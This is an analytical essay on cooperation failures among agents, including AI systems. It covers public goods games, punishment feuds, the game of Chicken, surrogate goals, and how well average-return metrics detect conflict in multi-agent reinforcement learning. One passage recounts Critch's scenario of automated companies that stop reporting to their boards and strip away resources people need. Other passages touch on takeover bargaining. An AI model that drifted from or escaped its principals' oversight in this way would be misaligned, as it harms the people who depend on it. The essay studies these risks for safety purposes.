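At a 10% risk of loss, a group that ignored the target did better on average than one that met it, leaving aside the value of the advertisement. At 50%, the two did equally well. Failure clearly cost the players money only at 90%, so the relevant result is that about half the groups failed at that level.

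Those groups did not face a simple Prisoner's Dilemma. If everyone else gives €20, a player who gives €18 makes the group miss its €120 target and swaps a certain €20 for a one-in-ten chance of keeping €22, so full cooperation is stable. Giving nothing is also stable, because no single player's €40 could reach the target. An arrangement in which three players give €30 and three give €10 is stable too, which creates a bargaining problem, because all six may want to reach the target and still disagree about who should pay more. A near miss is especially wasteful. A group that collects €118 has €122 left and keeps €12.20 of it on average, while a group that gave nothing would keep an average of €24.

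In the experiments reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, fear of crossing the threshold made cooperation almost certain when people knew where the threshold was, even if they were unsure how bad the consequences would be. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure of its location.

If six players would each lose €40 in a disaster, and the fund needed to prevent it is equally likely to be anywhere between €60 and €180, each euro added beyond €60 lowers the risk by 1/120. That is worth €2 to the group but only 33 cents to the player who pays, so the temptation to free-ride returns.

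### How groups sustain cooperation

Repetition is the simplest remedy. If the four players in the public goods game meet repeatedly, each can promise to contribute only as long as everyone else does. A free-rider then gains 6 tokens once and loses 6 in every later round, so free-riding loses tokens on average when the chance of another round exceeds one half. This works well between two players, because withdrawing cooperation hurts only the defector. In a larger group, as *When Punishment Pays* points out, it also hurts everyone who cooperated. Retaliation would do even more harm in the lake example, because responding to overfishing with more overfishing empties the lake.

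Excluding free-riders is a more targeted response. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) gave groups of four people a shared pool of money that could regrow up to a fixed limit. In each round, a planner divided money from the pool among the players, who chose how much to return. The money they returned then grew. When the planner gave everyone equal shares regardless of what they returned, only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds with all four players. When it paid players in proportion to what they had returned, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but never with all four players, because anyone who returned nothing was permanently excluded.

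Koster and colleagues then trained an AI planner to maximise the players' total earnings. It often excluded players, but only briefly. With this planner, 65% of games lasted, more than half of them with all four players, and total earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule. The advantage presumably came from giving excluded players a way back. The method requires someone who can control access, which is easier with a fund than with an aquifer under six farms.

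Ostrom spent decades studying what users do when no such planner exists. Her team screened more than 500 case studies of fisheries, irrigation systems and other shared resources. She had hoped to find specific rules that led to success, but gave up because the rules varied so much from place to place. The long-lived systems instead shared more general features. It was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and most users had a say in changing them. Monitors were users themselves or answered to users. Sanctions began very low and rose for repeat offenders, and people had cheap local ways to settle disputes. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's award adds that monitoring and enforcement work better when insiders carry them out.

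A low first penalty limits the harm done if the monitor misjudges someone. That person loses a little money and the arrangement survives, whereas a grim trigger would end cooperation permanently. Grim triggers are common in theory, but Ostrom's team found no group of harvesters that used one.

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) applies two further remedies from economics to AI agents. Both make agents pay for the harm they do to others. An authority can put a price on that harm, or it can issue a fixed number of permits and let agents trade them. For the lake, it could issue 50 permits a round, each good for one fish. A price has to be about right, and under either remedy someone has to stop agents from fishing without paying.

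### Sanctions are threats

A lake user who warns the others that they will be fined for taking more than 10 fish is making a deterrent threat, and carrying it out usually leaves both sides worse off. An attempt to stop free-riding can therefore create a means of mutual harm that did not exist when the users only shared the lake.

Agents can also free-ride on punishment. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a second-order dilemma, because everyone gains from enforcement but each agent would rather leave the burden to others. One solution is for an agent to bind itself to punish, but binding commitments also made threats dangerous when two parties bargained.

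Many experiments let a player spend 1 token to fine another player 3. In the public goods game above, when three players contribute and one does not, the free-rider has 22 tokens and the others have 12 each, for a total of 58. If one contributor then spends 3 tokens to fine the free-rider, the punisher is left with 9 and the free-rider with 13. The free-rider would have done better by contributing, which would have brought 16. But if the free-rider retaliates with an equal fine, the free-rider ends with 10 tokens, the punisher with none, and the group with 34.

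The group is now worse off than if nobody had ever contributed. It has suffered damage, meaning that its joint outcome has fallen below a chosen baseline, here the 40 tokens it began with. Free-riding could not have caused this damage. The group is 30 tokens short of its best outcome, 6 because of the missing contribution and 24 because of the two fines.

Experiments with people have produced the same pattern, though not everywhere. In the public goods experiment reported in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), players could punish those who had punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and these groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

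*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested whether the problem would go away with time. Thirty groups of four played for 30 rounds, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. The results below are averages per player for the second half of the game.

| | Contribution | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.45 | 22.67 |
| Punishment that nobody can avenge | 14.76 | 27.69 |
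| Punishment that players can avenge | 12.53 | 24.34 |

Players contributed far more when punishment was possible. But when they could retaliate against punishment, their earnings were not significantly higher than with no punishment, because some of them feuded and spending on fines did not decline. With only ten groups in each condition, a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Without any fines, players contributing 12.53 tokens would have earned about 27.5, so the fines cost each player roughly 3 tokens a round. On average, even the groups with feuds earned more than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

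In *I Dare You to Punish Me* (Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2012), 96 students each started with €20 and played three periods. In each period, they decided once whether to contribute €1, then had five rounds in which they could fine one another. Up to 80% of those who punished in a period also retaliated, and larger fines drew larger counter-fines. Anyone who measured only cooperation would have seen success, because the share of students who contributed rose from 48% to 72%. But the students left with an average of €13.41, and four had lost their entire €20.

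The design made that result likely, because full cooperation could have earned each student only €1.80 over the whole game, while a single fine could cost €3. Still, the result shows that a public goods game can leave people with much less than they started with once they can harm each other.

The broadest evidence comes from Alsobay and colleagues, who varied 14 features of the public goods game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. They measured efficiency on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone contributes everything. The feud above, which left the group with 34 tokens, would score −0.25. In the first wave, the option to punish raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered average efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. A second wave found a smaller drop, from 0.72 to 0.68, just short of statistical significance. At the extremes of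 that wave, the option to punish lowered efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

Whether players could talk to each other predicted the effect of punishment far better than any other feature. Ostrom's experiments support this. When participants could fine each other but not talk, the fines cost more than the extra cooperation was worth. Groups that discussed and chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the maximum, even after subtracting the fines. So the evidence against punishment applies mostly to uncoordinated punishment. The more favourable results are also open to doubt because, according to the review *Punishment*, most studies in which punishment increases cooperation prevent the target from retaliating.

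Free-riders sometimes punish cooperators. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports a Southern European experiment in which this reduced cooperation in the linear game. When the smallest contribution determined what everyone received, however, players punished less, and punishment made the group considerably better off.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that AI agents can also lose more to sanctions than they gain from cooperation. Seven copies of a language model played for 15 rounds, choosing in each round whether to join a group that allowed rewards and fines. If nobody had contributed or punished, each agent would have received 40 tokens a round. Agents running o3-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, at its highest setting contributed about 12.6 of their 20 tokens but received an average of only 36.95. Later models may behave differently,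 but with any model, experimenters should record losses from failure to cooperate and losses from enforcement separately.

The lake's users can lose money through conflict even when the lake stays full. Suppose four of them think everyone is entitled to 10 fish, while the fifth thinks shares should depend on family size and takes 14. The others cut back to 9 each to protect the lake, and fine the fifth, who sees the fines as theft and retaliates. The users still catch 50 fish a round and the lake stays full, so records of the fish stock wouldn't show the problem. They are losing money because they disagree about what counts as free-riding, just as Kokotajlo's two AI systems went to war over what counts as bullying.

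## Judging whether the loss is catastrophic

When two AI assistants fail to arrange a meeting, or two AI systems fight a war, they miss an outcome that each side would have preferred. To judge how serious the loss is, an observer needs to know more than how it happened. The observer has to choose a baseline to measure the loss against, then ask how much the parties had at risk, whether the parties can recover, whether the loss grows with the agents' power, and who bears it.

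### Measuring the loss

A baseline is an outcome that counts as no harm, usually the situation before the parties met. The choice of baseline affects the damage, which is the fall below it, but not the shortfall, which is measured from the best achievable outcome.

| Case | Best | Baseline | Actual | Shortfall | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game, nobody contributes | 64 | 40 | 40 | 24 | 0 |
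| Same game, after a feud over fines | 64 | 40 | 34 | 30 | 6 |
| Chicken, a crash costs each side 1,000 | 0 | 0 | −2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Lake emptied in round one, counting only the catch | 650 | 0 | 100 | 550 | 0 |
| Same lake, counting what it could go on supplying | 650 | 600 | 100 | 550 | 500 |

The drivers in Chicken would have had 0 each if they had never met, so the whole 2,000 is damage.

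The lake is harder to judge because the size of the loss depends on the baseline. Users who take 20 fish each in the first round empty the lake and end up with 100 fish, which is 100 more than they started with. Even if the baseline includes the 100 fish that were in the lake, they have lost nothing, because they caught them all. The loss appears only if the baseline includes what the lake could have gone on producing. It could have yielded 600 fish over twelve rounds and still been full at the end, so the users have lost 500, and each further round adds another 50. This is clearly the right baseline for people who live off the lake, though someone who has only just discovered it might defend one that leaves out future production.

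Joint totals also have limits, because they assume that a point means the same to everyone and don't show who lost. If a threat is carried out and the threatener loses 5 points while the target loses 50, the total is the same as in a fight where each side loses 27.5.

The size of a loss in a payoff table means little by itself, because whoever wrote the table chose the number. A better guide is the share of what people have or depend on that they could lose. In the public goods game without fines, the group as a whole cannot lose any of its 40 tokens. The port and the electricity supplier could lose much more, and so could a hospital that shares their power lines.

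Whether the users can recover from a loss can matter more than its size. If they leave ten fish in the lake, four doublings will fill it again, and they will have only a few lean rounds. If they take those ten as well, their catch will be only about a tenth larger, but the lake will stay empty.

None of these scales has a cutoff above which a loss is catastrophic. A workable rule is to call a loss catastrophic only if a large group of people loses most of what it depends on and cannot rebuild it. People with different values will want to change that rule, some of them considerably.

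### Does more destructive power mean larger losses?

Clifton's research agenda suggested that losses from inefficient bargaining may grow massively with the actors' capabilities. In the equilibrium of Chicken, which seems a natural model of this, losses instead shrink as capabilities grow.

Let both players get 0 if both yield. If only one yields, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. A crash gives each of them −K, where K is greater than 1 and stands for their destructive power. Suppose the other player dares with probability p. Yielding then gives an average payoff of

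0 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = −p,

and daring gives

1 × (1 − p) − K × p = 1 − p − Kp.

A player will randomise only if the two are equally good, which requires Kp = 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each player therefore dares with probability 1/K, and they crash with probability 1/K × 1/K = 1/K². A crash costs the pair 2K, and no other outcome costs the pair anything, because the winner's 1 cancels the loser's −1. The expected joint loss is

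2K × 1/K² = 2/K.

If crashes become 100 times as destructive, they also become 10,000 times as rare, and the average loss falls to a hundredth of what it was. In the other two equilibria, one player always yields, so crashes never happen.

This does not depend on the particular payoffs. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) includes a version of Chicken in which mutual swerving gives each player 3, daring against a swerver gives 5 to the darer and 1 to the swerver, and a crash gives each −9. Each player dares one time in six, so they crash one time in 36 and together lose an average of two thirds of a point compared with mutual swerving. If a crash gave each −99 instead, each would dare one time in 51, and their combined average loss would be only 0.08. Similarly, in Fearon's model of private information, a party with enough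 to lose in a war makes the safe demand.

The calculation assumes that the players become more careful as the stakes rise. If habit, error or a rigid commitment keeps the crash rate fixed at q, the expected joint loss is 2Kq, which grows with K. The last column below assumes one crash in every 10,000 encounters.

| K | Crash rate in the mixed equilibrium | Expected joint loss in that equilibrium | Expected joint loss at the fixed rate |
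|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.000002 | 200 |

So destructive power justifies alarm only if there is also a reason why the crash rate wouldn't fall, or a harm that the players leave out of K.

Bad timing can be such a reason. Suppose two developers fix their systems' bargaining rules when K is 10, so that each system dares one time in ten, which is sensible at those stakes. Years later, the systems control far more and K is 1,000, but nobody has changed the rules. The systems still crash one time in a hundred, and the expected joint loss is 20, which is 10,000 times the equilibrium figure. False alarms that set off automatic retaliation have the same effect, because a faulty sensor's error rate doesn't fall when the weapons become more destructive.

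The danger comes from commitments that players make without weighing the eventual stakes, as Kokotajlo expects agents in a hurry to do. Commitment alone does not create this danger, because a player who must choose whether to bind itself before seeing the other's choice is still playing Chicken and has the same reason to hold back when a crash would be terrible.

More capable agents may also make fewer mistakes, which is a fair objection to the last column of the table. But the expected loss falls only if the error rate falls faster than destructive power rises. If power grows a hundredfold and errors become a hundred times rarer, the expected loss stays the same. Even a low crash rate may add up to many crashes over enough encounters. At K = 1,000, even the equilibrium produces about a thousand crashes in a billion encounters.

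The prospect of a large loss makes players careful in Chicken but does not deter free-riding. Suppose each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can gain 1 by doing something that reduces the other's payoff by L + 1. Each does so however large L is, so both end up with −L and the joint loss is 2L. A player who dares in Chicken risks suffering the crash, whereas here each player's loss comes mainly from what the other does.

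Repeating the game restores some restraint. If the players use a grim trigger strategy, they can sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least 1/(1 + L), so a larger L makes cooperation easier to sustain. Repetition doesn't help if the first mutual defection destroys what the players need for another round.

Power also changes how much free-riders can destroy. If the five lake users had nets that held only 5 fish each, they could take at most 25 a round, and the lake would refill every time, however selfish they were. With nets that hold 20 fish, they can empty it in one round. For public goods, greater capability can instead remove the dilemma. In the four-player game, this happens once the multiplier reaches 4, and until then the shortfall stays below 120 tokens, three times what the group started with.

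### Harms that the agents do not count

Suppose that in a Chicken crash each player loses K and people outside the game lose H in total. The players' choices depend only on K, so they still crash at the rate 1/K², and the outsiders lose H/K² per encounter on average. With K = 10 and H = 1,000,000, the two players together lose an average of 0.2 per encounter, while the outsiders lose 10,000.

This gets worse when the agents lose less from conflict. AI systems that fight with replaceable machines may lose very little, so K can be small while H is enormous. If K drops below 1, daring becomes the better choice whatever the other player does, because a crash is now less bad for a player than backing down. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the players crash every time. They can do so without making any mistake, and both may regard the outcome as minor.

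A system that faithfully serves its principal will count only the harm its principal cares about. This may be a small part of the total, particularly when the people at risk live elsewhere or haven't been born. Even if each of ten principals cares about a different tenth of the victims, each system has no reason to weigh the harm to the other nine tenths, which is again a free-riding problem.

Some researchers see this as the main danger. Hammond and colleagues, citing Critch and Krueger (2020) among others, note that aligning each AI agent with its own principal doesn't prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. Their list of open problems includes who should be held responsible for harms that no single AI system caused. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes futures in which humanity dies out without any single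 human or automated agency causing it.

In one of Critch's stories, automated companies form a "production web". Those that need the least human involvement work faster and win more business, so they increasingly trade with one another, until together they can operate without any outside company. Each pursues close to maximum production in its own industry. Over time they use up or destroy things people need to survive but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. People realise what is happening too late to stop them, because by then the companies' facilities are well defended and supply most of what people rely on.

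One objection is that these companies' systems are just misaligned. A system that served its shareholders well would notice that they were running out of food and air, and would work as hard to secure those as to build factories. It could also warn the board and help the companies negotiate a treaty.

Critch answers that alignment comes in degrees. A board may tell its automated chief executive to stop checking in because the meetings slow the company down. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but a company that kept them alone would fall behind. Small departures then compound. A company that keeps 99.99% of what its owners want at each step has only about 37% left after 10,000 steps. This explains how owners could lose control of their companies without anyone intending it, but it explains less well why systems that are still mostly aligned would keep ignoring a shortage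 that threatened their owners' lives. The argument is therefore more convincing for gradual harm than for extinction.

An experiment that adds up only the agents' rewards would count the production web as a success. To detect this kind of loss, an experimenter has to include someone who is not part of the bargain and record what happens to them.

### What different values count as a catastrophe

Suppose two AI-run coalitions cannot agree on how to divide a vast supply of newly accessible resources. They might leave it unused forever. They might fight over it with unmanned machines and destroy half of it. Or one might threaten to torture many people unless it gets its way, and then carry out the threat. All three outcomes are inefficient, but their ranking depends on what one values.

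People who give priority to preventing suffering worry most about the torture. In its 2021 overview, the Center on Long-Term Risk counted cases in which agents deliberately cause great suffering among the largest s-risks in expectation. S-risks are risks of suffering that is significant compared with all the suffering expected in the future. Deliberate harm differs from the usual harms of war because the agent causing it looks for outcomes the victim would hate. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, points out that an AI system that has learned human preferences might face threats to violate them as effectively as possible, for instance by killing people.

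On a suffering-focused view, unused resources are hardly a loss, since nobody suffers when nothing happens. A critic can reply that torture occurs only if someone threatens it, the target refuses, and the threatener follows through, while neglect and waste require much less. Defenders of the suffering-focused view can answer that the worst cases may be bad enough to make up most of the expected harm even if they are improbable. The disagreement is therefore partly about probabilities and partly about values.

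Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do, may count the unused resources as a catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that conflict could itself be an existential risk, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. It could also make other existential risks more likely, or waste so much that civilisation falls far short of its potential. The center still considers its work on conflict more clearly important for people who prioritise reducing suffering.

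For longtermists, then, a large enough shortfall can be catastrophic even without any damage, which brings undersupplied public goods much closer to war in severity. But it is hard to know where to draw the line, because nearly every inefficiency is enormous when multiplied by the size of the galaxy. Considering whether the loss is permanent helps at least somewhat. If the two coalitions reach a deal after ten years, they lose ten years' use of the resources, whereas if they lock in incompatible claims, they may lose all use of them.

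Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, treats catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems as a distinct existential risk. Aligning the systems would not remove it, and developers could not safely leave the systems to solve it themselves. Developers could build separate but compatible systems, or one joint system. Torges thinks the joint system looks better from an altruistic point of view, but that developers have at least weak reasons of their own to prefer separate ones.

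Critch's concern does not fit neatly into either position, because it is about whether people survive, and in the production web they could die out without the companies fighting or intending any harm. The machines might even use resources very efficiently. Most people would readily call this a disaster, but a longtermist who cared only about total value, and thought the machines' activities valuable, could in principle disagree with Critch.

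### Making a breakdown less severe

If the parties' ideas of fairness differ, full agreement may be impossible. Baumann argues in a 2022 thesis that agents should then preserve as much cooperation as they can and keep their punishments proportionate. Researchers in a related area try to make failure less destructive without first settling who deserves what.

Making crashes milder can increase the average loss. If a crash in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's game gave each player −2 instead of −9 and nothing else changed, each would dare two times in five instead of one in six. They would crash in 16% of encounters, up from about 3%, and the average joint loss would rise from 0.67 to 1.6. Milder crashes help only if the players keep bargaining as though a crash were as bad as before.

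A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and leave the decision to expert representatives. If both send an army to claim it, the war gives each country −5. The countries can instead tell their representatives to make their demands without armies, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −5. The representatives face the same choices as before, so they should clash exactly as often. When they do, there is no war and each country gets 1. Each instruction applies only if the other country has given the same one, since otherwise a country could cheat by sending its army.

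This method has an advantage over an ordinary compromise because neither country needs to predict what the representatives will do or decide what division would be fair. In Chicken, each side may expect the other to back down, in which case neither will see a coin toss as an improvement. Agreement is easier when the problem is free-riding, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players know that they will otherwise both defect, so if they can bind themselves, an agreement to cooperate is clearly better for both.

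Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply the idea to players who act for themselves. Their version of Chicken gives the second player an extra option, to concede, which yields 8 for the first player and 0 for the second. The second player would not concede unprompted, but conceding creates a larger total to share. The players commit to act and pay each other according to what they write on a piece of paper, and each then writes "dare" or "swerve". They can arrange the terms so that each gets −2 on average if both dare and 4 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 3. Because all the payoffs have shifted together, each player still dares one time in six. Both therefore dare as often as before, but a lottery now decides what follows, and only five in twelve of these clashes lead to a real crash.

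Without the extra option, every outcome except the crash already totals 6, so there is nothing to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld then add an outsider, who buys a contract that pays 24 if the players clash. After a clash, the players avoid the crash but pay the outsider 24, which leaves each with −9, as before. Their incentives therefore stay the same, but the wealth goes to the outsider instead of being destroyed. The players also keep the price of the contract, which would be two thirds of a point if the buyer expected the mixed equilibrium. This assumes that the players can afford the payment and that their losses can be transferred, but many of the worst losses, such as deaths, cannot be.

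The same reasoning applies to threats, which an agent can make less destructive by adopting a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal for others to threaten. In Baumann's example, Alice comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob then threatens to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Alice gives in as often as she would have before, but nobody dies if she refuses.

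Suppose that when a threat is carried out, the threatener loses 5 and the target loses 50, and that targets refuse one threat in ten. The average combined loss is then 5.5 per threat made. If every threat is instead directed at a surrogate goal, and carrying it out still loses the threatener 5 but the target nothing, threats are carried out just as often but the average loss falls to 0.5. The target still gives in to the other nine threats, so surrogate goals matter most to those who fear executed threats and do little for anyone worried about extortion.

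Baumann argues that adopting a surrogate goal should leave threats about as attractive as before. If it makes threats easier, there will be more of them. If it makes them harder, threateners have a reason to punish the target for adopting the goal, and they would do so by attacking something it really values. The threatener must also believe that the target cares about the surrogate. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this balance is hard to get right because the two sides often won't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

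*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to give language-model agents a surrogate goal of preventing others from burning money. It uses 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary and a surrogate threat. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. The agent should give in to both threats equally often.

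Two methods worked much better than explaining this in a prompt. One was to train the model further on examples. The other was to have it detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary one, and respond to the rewritten version in a fresh context, where it couldn't see that the original threat was harmless. The rewriting method had the fewest side effects. The researchers did the further training on GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current systems. They also tested only the target's side, and a surrogate goal protects people only if the threatener goes along with it.

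The Center on Long-Term Risk raises a problem of moral hazard, in which protection from the consequences encourages people to take more risk. An agent that expects conflict to be softened may demand more. It might demand 60% from everyone, even though it would demand only 50% from those it knew would refuse to take part in the scheme. Its conflicts with those who refuse are then more frequent, and they are not softened. The parties may also want different improvements, which gives them something new to bargain over.

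In another of the center's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the control over those values. The other demands 80% and has set a doomsday device to go off if it is refused. If the talks fail, a program that renegotiates could have both agents attempt a takeover without using the device. That outcome is better for both agents, and presumably for everyone else. But the method guarantees an improvement only for the parties to the bargain, and other people could still lose everything in the takeover.

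## Checking what an average return can detect

Researchers who train AI agents together usually judge them by their average return. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, write that a group's collective return clearly indicates how well its agents coordinate. That is mostly right for free-riding, because agents that empty a lake or stop paying into a shared fund soon earn less on average. But the average can stay high, or even rise, while agents attack one another. One well-known experiment produced both results.

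### Twelve learners in one orchard

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve agents in a simulated orchard and rewarded each for the apples it picked. The chance that a picked apple would grow back depended on how many others still hung nearby. It was 10% per step with more than four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none, so a patch picked bare stayed bare until the next episode began with a full orchard. Each agent had its own neural network, saw only part of the map and learned only from its own rewards.

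The agents could also fire a "time-out beam", which removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. A hit did not directly change either agent's score, but the target could not pick apples while it was out, and the shooter spent a little time chasing and aiming.

Perolat and colleagues argued that one cannot track such a group with a single number, so they used four measures and averaged each over episodes. In the formulas below, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in an episode, R_i is agent i's return, and t_i is the average step at which agent i collected its rewards.

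Efficiency = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / T

Equality = 1 − D / (2N × (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N)), where D is the sum of |R_i − R_j| over every i and j

Sustainability = (t_1 + t_2 + … + t_N) / N

Peace = N − (total steps that all agents spent in time-out) / T

Efficiency is the average return in different units. If each of the twelve agents picks 100 apples in 1,000 steps, efficiency is 1.2 apples per step. Equality is 1 when all returns are the same and, with twelve agents, 1/12 when one agent takes everything. Sustainability is about 500 if the agents pick steadily throughout the episode, and about 100 if they pick everything in the first 200 steps. Peace is 12 if nobody fires. If every agent takes two hits, the group loses 600 agent-steps and peace falls to 11.4.

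Training went through three phases, which the researchers call naivety, tragedy and maturity. At first the agents wandered at random and picked whatever they came across, and efficiency was close to its highest level. The beam brought them no benefit, and they soon stopped using it.

After about 900 episodes, the agents had become skilled pickers and stripped the orchard bare roughly halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. An agent that had a smaller orchard to itself learned to leave enough apples to regrow, so bad planning doesn't explain the drop.

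From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually slightly exceeded their original levels, while peace steadily declined. The agents had learned to shoot a rival and take the apples it would have picked, first when apples were scarce and later even when they were plentiful. Because some agents were always in time-out, fewer were picking at any moment, and the trees had time to recover. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents frequently exhausted the orchard before the episode ended.

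Someone watching only the average return would have seen the tragedy but could easily have mistaken the recovery for restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses the same kind of orchard, attributes sustainability there to the exclusion of competing agents, not to voluntary restraint.

Whether the recovery is good depends on what the beam represents. The rewards are the same whether a hit represents sending a fishing boat back to port for a few weeks or killing its crew. In the first case, the agents have invented a crude quota. In the second, they are at war, and the average return improves as the war spreads.

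The agents shot too much even if apples are all that counts. Late in training, an agent collected more apples by using the beam whatever the others did, but the group's average return was highest when seven agents did not use it. Averaging over agents can also hide differences between parts of the map. In one variant, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. It drove the others out of a small territory and kept the apples there growing, while the other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the map.

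### Which measures researchers report now

The four measures are still in use nine years later. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) applies them to Gathering and to Cleanup, a public goods game in which apples grow only while somebody cleans a polluted river. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) also uses the measures from Perolat and colleagues.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that let agents reward or penalise one another. The main score for Harvest-12, its twelve-agent orchard, is sustainability, and an appendix gives all four measures. When the researchers changed the size of the rewards during training, an existing method called MATE usually lost sustainability, yet in most of these conditions it was more peaceful than the method the paper proposes. As in the 2017 experiment, the more peaceful group took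 worse care of its trees.

Some researchers add measures beyond the average return. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) measures how often agents fire the beam and how long the apples last. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, report the mean return alongside inequality, how long the orchard lasts and how widely the agents share the cleaning. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, compare 16 training algorithms in 20 environments that mix cooperation with competition, and still include aggregate returns among their results.

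These measures make it much easier to tell a thriving commons from a ruined one, and greed from misfortune, but they help less with detecting catastrophe. The four measures from 2017 are themselves averages over episodes, and a count of beam shots measures how often agents fight but not how much a fight destroys. At least five kinds of failure can still go undetected.

### Disasters too rare for the test

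Suppose a company has to choose between two policies for its bargaining agent. Policy A earns 60 points in every episode. Policy B earns 100, except that once in 1,000 episodes the talks collapse into a fight and it earns −10,000. B's mean return is

0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 89.9,

so B ranks first.

A test of 100 episodes probably won't reveal B's problem. The probability that it contains no fight is 0.999^100, or about 90%. In that case the company records a mean of exactly 100 with no variation, so an error bar gives no warning. If the test includes one fight, the mean is −1, and B looks far worse than it is. A test of this size can't produce a mean near the true value of 89.9.

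Running many more episodes would make the estimate more accurate, but even if the company knew both means exactly, it would still choose B as long as the loss from the fight stayed below 39,900 points. Someone who trusts averages can reply that this choice is correct if the points measure everything that matters, because B's extra earnings in the other 999 episodes outweigh that loss.

That is a fair reply when the gains can make up for the loss, for instance when a large firm runs thousands of small negotiations and survives the bad ones. It fails when a fight destroys the firm, because the firm then has no later episodes in which to recover the points. Over 1,000 episodes, B has a 63% chance of at least one fight. As in any payoff table, someone also chose the figure of −10,000, and it may have little to do with the real harm.

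Many dangerous events would be rarer than this. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, a crash that loses each player 1,000 points happens about once in a million encounters. Altmann and colleagues trained each of their algorithms 20 times, for 4,000 rounds of 10 episodes each time, or 800,000 episodes in total. A one-in-a-million event would still have a 45% chance of never occurring in that many episodes. This matters for training as well as testing, since agents that learn by trial and error can't learn from an outcome that never occurs.

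### Games in which nothing can be destroyed

A longer test won't help if the environment offers no way to do serious damage. A quick check is to work out the lowest return an agent could get.

The worst possible return in the 2017 orchard, as in Gathering, is zero. A group that fights for the whole episode and picks no apples scores the same as a group that never played. In Harvest-12, each agent loses 0.01 points per step, so the worst possible return over 250 steps is −2.5, the value of two and a half apples. High returns in these games are evidence that agents can share apples, but not that they would refrain from destroying one another's property, because the games don't let them destroy any.

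The Coin Game, another standard environment, comes closer. Red and blue coins appear on a grid, and a player gains 1 point for picking up any coin. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so the pair's total falls by 1. Altmann and colleagues calculate that, in a simplified version, two players who take only their own coins average 0.5 points each per step, while two who take every coin average 0. Players who both take everything therefore score less than they could have, but no less than if neither had collected any coins.

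Wei and colleagues use versions of Cleanup and of the orchard in which fighting directly lowers the return. Their punishing beam takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the user, while an apple is worth 1, so two agents that hit each other once need 102 apples to make up the loss. A feuding population will have a visibly poor return in these versions. A good return is therefore much stronger evidence that agents aren't feuding than it is when a hit only removes the target for 25 steps.

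Resets also make ruin less serious in the game than it would be outside it. During the tragedy phase, the agents in the 2017 experiment repeatedly ruined their orchard and received a new one each episode. Outcomes began to improve only after about 600 episodes. The researchers concluded that trial-and-error learning may be a powerful way to reach sustainable use of a commons. It was within the game, but a town with one aquifer would not get 600 attempts to learn how to manage it.

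The standard measures also assume that rewards are never negative. Sustainability is calculated only from the times when agents gain something, so it leaves out losses. Equality stops making sense once returns are negative. If two agents end a feud with returns of −10 and −30, then D is 40, the sum of returns is −40, and equality is 1 + 40/160 = 1.25, although perfect equality is 1. A researcher who adds a destructive action to one of these games also needs to change the measures.

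### Partners that trained together

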